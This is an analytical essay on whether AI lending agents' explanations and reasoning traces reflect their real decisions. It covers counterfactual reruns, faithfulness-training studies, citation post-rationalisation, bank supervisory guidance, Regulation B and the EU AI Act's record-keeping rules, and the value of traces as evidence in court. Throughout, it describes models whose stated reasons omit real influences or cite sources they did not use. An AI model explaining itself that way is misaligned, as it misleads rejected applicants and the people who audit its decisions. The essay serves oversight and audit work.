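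Some facts cannot change alone. To reduce debt payments from 41% to 28% of income, the lender must change either the payments or the income, and then the bank statements too. If it gives the applicant four years in the job but leaves an older payslip from another employer in the file, the agent might refuse her because of the contradiction. The lender can change related facts together, but then it learns only their combined effect. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited their occupation. It reversed the prediction when the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but the test does not show which of them mattered.

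The number of reruns is also a problem. The illustration takes 400 runs for one refusal, so a lender that refuses 20,000 applicants a year would need 8 million runs, not counting controls or combinations. Testing a sample would take far fewer, but it would not establish the reasons for any refusal outside the sample.

The published evidence that such checks improve explanations comes from outside lending. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) added counterfactual checks to a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. The system proposes changes that should reverse its decision. With the checks, the share that did so rose from 41% to 58%, though about two in five still failed. The system's explanations also adjusted more consistently when the researchers removed important evidence, scoring 0.76 instead of 0.57.

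### Training a model to explain itself

Developers can try to make the explanations more faithful. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers. In one task, the models received eight facts about a mortgage application and had to reproduce the decision of a fictional decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Each model first wrote a short coded list of partial decisions, such as whether income was below $110,000. It then produced the answer and the explanation from this list in separate requests, so it could not adjust either to fit the other.

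Without the list, the answer and the explanation pointed to the same outcome in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. With it, they always agreed, and at least 97% of the answers were correct. In a harder decision-tree task, the models made more mistakes, but nearly always the same ones in the answer and the explanation. Cahlik and colleagues also flipped some of the partial decisions in the lists written by one model. Almost all the changes carried over into both the answer and the explanation, which is good evidence that the list determined both.

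Real lending is more complicated, and a lender whose policy did fit into a small decision tree could run the tree itself and read the reasons from it. The mortgage applications also contained no free text. Agreement between an answer and its explanation does not show what influenced the list of partial decisions. If a covering letter affected one of those decisions, the answer and the explanation would both repeat that decision without mentioning the letter.

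Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded models directly for disclosing what had influenced them. The researchers inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. The model earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. For example, adding the word "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's view of the person's motive, in which case a good explanation would mention the secrecy. Unlike a grader that penalises embarrassing remarks, this method gives the model a lower score for leaving out a real influence.

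The correlation between an inserted hint influencing the answer and appearing in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen3 8B. Half of the test cases contained an insertion that mattered. If errors were split evenly between omissions and false mentions, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that the model mentioned about 42 of every 50 insertions that mattered and about 8 of every 50 that did not. Despite this large improvement, a lender would still send many inaccurate notices.

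The models also learned little about disclosing kinds of influence that their training did not cover. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints, and the researchers found no comparable transfer from hints to words, or in Qwen in either direction. An agent that has learned to disclose the effect of debt may not disclose the effect of spelling. Before training began, the researchers also recorded which insertions affected the models' decisions. Training may have changed those decisions as well as the explanations, and Cheah and colleagues caution that this could account for part of the gain.

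Developers have no set of explanations they know to be faithful, so they have to train models on approximations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a word that influenced the model's answer and uses it to construct a "pseudo-faithful" explanation. This is manageable when classifying a short message as positive or negative, but a loan file contains many more possible influences, some of which matter only in combination. No published study seems to have trained a model to disclose its reasons for real credit or insurance decisions.

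### Linking every claim to a record

A lender can also require its agent to support every factual claim with a record. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard format for this. A claim such as "debt payments take 41% of income" would include the value, its source and how the agent obtained it. Software could later fetch the record, confirm that it had not changed, and compare its value with the one in the claim. An inference such as "this much debt makes default likely" is harder to verify. If a language model does the checking, an auditor can repeat the check but may get a different answer.

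Such links would catch a common error. In Rastogi's experiments, about 32% of the models' claims that a specific fact was missing were wrong, because the profile contained it. A loan agent would make the same mistake if it refused an applicant for not providing proof of income when the payslips were in the file.

But the links do not show what the decision was based on. Kadaboina acknowledges that the format can establish only whether the record of the decision withstands scrutiny, not whether an applicant is creditworthy. He presents a reason linked to its source as the record that the CFPB's 2023 circular, since withdrawn, required. In the loan case, the figures for debt and time in the job would both pass the check, but the notice would still omit the letter.

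A model can cite a source that it did not use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the statement depends on the source. A model can generate an answer from its training and then find a document that agrees.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite the wrong source. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, although the article was still available. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the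 altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims. Three versions of the model trained to search using rewards for correct answers were no more faithful.

Strict evidence requirements can also block correct findings. In the medical billing system, a finding that the notes supported or contradicted an item counted only if the model quoted the notes word for word. This rule blocked 21 findings, 19 of them correct. In one of the correct findings, Gemma 4 31B determined that the notes ruled out an examination the doctor had billed for, but the system could not reject the bill because the model supplied no quotation. The check was also easy to pass, since it only confirmed that the quoted text appeared in the notes, and Hölter and colleagues point out that a single matching letter or digit would have been enough.

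The links may be most useful to a lender when compared with the log, to find documents that the agent opened but didn't cite in any of its claims. If the covering letter is one of them, the lender has a good reason to run a counterfactual test on the letter.

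## What is a stored trace worth to a bank supervisor or a court?

A lender that chooses its stated reasons by testing may still store the agent's trace. A bank examiner might read it to see whether the lender has the agent under control, and a lawyer might read it to learn why the agent refused a particular applicant. The trace can be useful to them by showing what to check, even if it doesn't fully explain the decision.

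### What US bank supervisors say

From 2011, US banks managed the risks of their scoring models under guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, issued as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 and Federal Reserve SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance describes how banks can validate and monitor other models, but supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it.

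If the lender in the loan case is a bank and replaces a statistical scorecard with an agent, the guidance stops covering its loan decisions just as they become harder to explain. If the agent only extracts facts and a scorecard decides, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the extraction. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit language models, but that the risk lies in not replacing it.

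The OCC issued a partial replacement on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin introduced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

Under the framework, a bank could apply stricter controls as the potential consequences of a failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. An agent that can refuse loans would presumably be fairly high-risk and may warrant closer human oversight and more independent validation.

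According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework acknowledges that AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain but don't change a bank's legal obligations. A bank may consider explainability when it classifies a use by risk, and its rules on data quality, access and retention may extend to logs. The framework lists testing and "Documentation & Auditability" among the components that provide evidence that controls keep working. The appropriate rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

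The OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). That is why most of these suggestions use the word "may", and why an examiner could not use the framework to fault a bank for failing to keep traces. But the OCC expects banks to obey the law, so an examiner who found inaccurate adverse action notices could rely on Regulation B.

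A stored trace could lead an examiner to such notices. Suppose she samples 300 refusals and finds 12 traces that comment on the applicant's writing, although none of the notices mentions it. The comments do not prove that the writing mattered, but they justify asking the bank to rerun those 12 cases with the letters corrected. She should also ask for reruns of some of the other 288, because the writing may have mattered there too.

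### Is the light approach enough?

The agencies are holding back mainly because the technology is changing too fast. The OCC also wants to encourage innovation and to treat new and old technologies alike. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks must still confront the risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely.

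State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have been more specific. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Federal regulators, by contrast, have new standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A missing trace is the kind of documentation gap that federal examiners are now less likely to pursue.

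The pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test or file format. It is a weaker reason not to ask a bank how often its notices are accurate, because that question will still apply to the next model.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group says the framework does not address the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets also argues that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

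The charge of inconsistency has some merit. The framework does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk they are willing to accept) for AI, yet Morrison Foerster's summary lists setting one among the things a board may do. The complaint about boards is only partly right, because the same passage also lists assigning responsibility for AI as an option for boards.

In a broader report a week earlier, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Most rejected consumers already have a right to specific reasons, so the guarantee would add little unless someone also checked that the reasons were true. Without that check, a bank could comply by sending applicants trace summaries. The audits would help applicants more if auditors reran a sample of refusals.

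Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, raised a different concern in November. He warned, PYMNTS reported, that rent and employment records used in underwriting can serve as proxies for unfair lending. In the loan case, even if the trace correctly reports that the agent counted the applicant's seven months in her job against her, short employment could still be a proxy for something else, such as recent immigration. A supervisor could find that out only by comparing many applicants, and the stored traces would at least show how often the agent relied on time in the job.

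### Does Regulation B require the lender to keep the trace?

Regulation B requires a lender to keep certain records for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, or 12 months for most business credit. The records include the application, the adverse action notice and "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". The rule predates language models, so it does not mention traces.

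A trace fits the quoted words literally, because the agent writes down a debt ratio of 41% and then uses that text in computing its decision. "Information" seems best read to include reasoning about the applicant as well as facts, though no court appears to have ruled on this. A lender could object that the word covers only facts, but the wording has no such limit, and it would be odd to let a lender discard the worksheet on which an underwriter had calculated the ratio.

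Under the official commentary, a lender that enters items from an application into a computerised system may keep only those items if the system decides mechanically from them alone. A lender that calls its agent mechanical could also argue, then, that it needs to keep only the inputs. Those inputs would include everything the agent read, including the covering letter and whatever the tool calls returned, and a lender that thinks of its records as fields on a form might not keep them all.

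The commentary also excuses a lender from keeping a paper copy of a document if its computer can regenerate all the pertinent information promptly. A scorecard can meet this condition because it gives the same application the same points every time. An agent that reruns the application will write a different trace and may reach a different decision, so the lender has to store the original trace.

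A lender that rents its model may hold the original trace as an encrypted file, and it could not be sure that the provider would still be able or willing to decrypt that file two years later. The lender could also store a summary if it had switched summaries on, but Regulation B does not expressly require it to.

The 25-month retention period is also shorter than the five years that applicants generally have to sue. A lender that keeps records only as long as the rule requires may have lawfully deleted them by the time an applicant files a complaint. The lender must keep records longer if it learns that a regulator is investigating it.

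### Do the AI Act's logging duties cover the trace?

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, although they will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to automatically record "events" relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring how it operates. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the firm that uses the system. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

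Opening the covering letter is clearly an event, but it is less clear whether a paragraph of reasoning is one. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Nothing on that list resembles reasoning, which suggests that the drafters meant logs to record what the system did.

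On balance, the articles require the log of tool calls and documents but probably not the trace. A supervisor could argue that the trace is also required, because Article 12 defines the events to be logged by their purpose, and an agent writing "she is probably foreign" while assessing a loan is plainly relevant to identifying a risk. But the Act lets the designer decide how to make such risks traceable, and a designer could choose tool logs and regular reruns instead of storing the trace.

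The condition about control leaves another gap. A lender that builds a credit agent on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of the high-risk system, so both duties to keep logs fall on the lender. But the company that supplied the model holds the readable reasoning, so the lender can say the reasoning is outside its control.

### How a trace can help the lender

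A trace is more credible than an explanation the lender writes after a complaint. If the applicant's lawyer alleges that the lender invented the debt problem to cover up discrimination, the lender can produce a trace, recorded at the time of the refusal, that shows how the agent calculated the 41%. Courts that reject after-the-fact reasons, as in the employer health plan cases, would at least have no objection to the timing. The trace could also show an honest mistake, such as a car loan the agent counted twice.

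The date on a stored trace proves when the agent wrote the text, but not that the text explains the refusal. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate computer output by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. A lender can easily show in this way that the agent produced the words at 14:07. It would have trouble showing that the words give the grounds for the decision, because experiments have found that traces can omit factors that influenced a model's answer. A judge could sensibly admit the trace as evidence of what the agent wrote and when, but refuse to rely on it as evidence of why the lender refused the loan.

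In August 2025, a committee of the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. The draft applied the reliability standard for expert witnesses to machine output offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet that standard. The standard requires, among other things, sufficient data and a reliable method. A trace offered on its own as proof of why an agent refused a loan would be unlikely to meet it.

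The lender's hardest task is to use the trace to prove that something did not matter. Suppose a judge initially thinks it equally likely that the letter did or did not influence the refusal. Assume that a trace reveals such an influence 16% of the time, as in Duzan and Stickland's everyday choices, and that 1% of traces wrongly suggest an influence when there was none. If the trace shows no sign of the letter's influence, the probability that the letter mattered is

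0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.99) = 0.46

The judge's estimate should therefore fall only from 50% to 46%. If the trace does suggest that the letter mattered, the estimate should rise to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.01), or 94%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, particularly the 1%, but a trace with these error rates is much stronger evidence for the applicant when it suggests the letter mattered than for the lender when it doesn't.

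### How a trace can hurt the lender

The most obvious danger is a factor that appears in the trace but not in the notice. If the loan agent wrote "the covering letter is poorly written, which raises doubts about her reliability", the applicant could argue that the lender left out a principal reason. The lender could reply that the letter did not affect the decision. That may be true, because traces sometimes mention factors that make no difference to the outcome. But the lender would need reruns to prove it, and without them the agent's sentence would probably be more persuasive than the lender's reply.

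A remark about a protected characteristic is worse for the lender. Since the 2026 changes to Regulation B, an applicant who alleges discrimination needs evidence of intent, which is hard to find. A trace that contains "she is probably foreign" might be the best evidence she could get. The lender could hardly dismiss it as a "stray remark", because the system that refused her application wrote it while deciding. Courts often discount stray remarks, following a concurring opinion in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), when they come from people who took no part in the decision.

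The lender could still argue that software has no intentions and that no employee ever saw the sentence. Courts have not settled how to treat this argument. It becomes much weaker if the lender routinely monitors its traces, has seen similar remarks before and has kept the agent running. This gives lenders an incentive not to read their own records, but the incentive is limited because an inaccurate notice violates Regulation B whether or not anyone meant to discriminate.

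Deleting the awkward sentence is also risky. Regulation B lets a lender keep information that it may not use in its decision if the applicant or someone else supplied it without the lender specifically requesting it. A mention of her birthplace in the covering letter would qualify. The agent's own guess about her origin fits the rule less clearly, but a lender that edited its traces would have to explain why it later revised a record supposedly made at the time of the decision.

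### Can the applicant's lawyer obtain it?

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents that the other possesses or controls, as long as the burden is proportionate. No published order seems to have required a lender to produce an agent's reasoning trace. The closest rulings come from the copyright suits by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

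Those logs contained users' prompts and the chatbot's answers, not its reasoning. But OpenAI had objected on grounds of privacy and relevance, as a lender would. An applicant might want the traces of approved borrowers with similar debts, to see whether the agent overlooked in their cases what it counted against her. The New York orders suggest that a court could protect other customers' privacy by requiring a sample with the names removed.

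Whether a trace is relevant depends on the legal claim. In the suit against UnitedHealth over its care-prediction program, the court denied the plaintiffs the source code because the surviving claims concerned a promise about who would make decisions. A suit over an inaccurate adverse action notice concerns what actually led to the refusal, so the applicant would have a stronger argument for obtaining the trace and the system's instructions.

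If the lender holds only an encrypted file, the applicant's lawyer could subpoena the model's provider, but the provider may have deleted the readable version and would certainly object on trade-secret grounds. If the lender never switched on summaries, there may be nothing readable to obtain. Once the lender expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the lender.

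Regulation B's "self-test" privilege protects the results of tests that a lender runs voluntarily to check its compliance. The tests must produce facts that the loan files do not contain, and the lender must correct any likely violation it finds. Counterfactual reruns appear to qualify when the lender runs them to check compliance, because they create new decisions. Reruns that it uses to choose the reasons for a notice probably do not, because they are part of its ordinary business. The lender also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its defence, so it cannot show a court the reruns that support its trace while withholding the ones that contradict it.

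### What a court would need before trusting a trace

To test whether a trace is faithful, an expert would have to repeat the decision under the same conditions. The table lists the records needed to do this.

| Record | Why the court needs it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Another version may decide differently and omit different factors | The provider updates or retires the model |
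| Full inputs, including the lender's instructions and policy | A small change in the instructions can create or remove a bias | The lender keeps the application but not the prompt |
| Log of tool calls with the results they returned | The agent must see the same documents again | The credit file has changed since the refusal |
| The trace, marked as raw or summarized | A summary may have dropped the decisive remark | The lender stores both under one label |
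| Results of reruns with facts changed | They measure what altered the outcome | The lender tested only the reasons it had already given |

Industry guidance covers part of this list. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of a framework for AI in financial services, recommends recording an agent's inputs, reasoning steps and outcomes as they occur instead of reconstructing them later. It also recommends cryptographic protection that would expose later changes to the log. This protects against a forged trace but not an unfaithful one. A lender that rents its model also usually cannot record the full reasoning steps.

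The model may be the hardest item to preserve. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. If an applicant sued a lender in the fourth year after such a model refused her, nobody outside the provider could run it again. Rerunning her application on its successor would be of little use, because it would only show how the successor assesses her letter. A lender can avoid this problem by running an openly available model on its own machines and archiving a copy. Otherwise, it has to rerun applications while the provider still offers the model, at least for a sample of refusals and for every applicant who complains.

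Those results would let the court assess this trace without deciding how far to trust reasoning traces in general. If the reruns showed that correcting the letter would usually have led to approval, a trace that listed only debt and employment as reasons would be wrong about this refusal, no matter how early it was timestamped. If the reruns showed that the correction made almost no difference, the letter's absence from the trace would no longer count against the lender.
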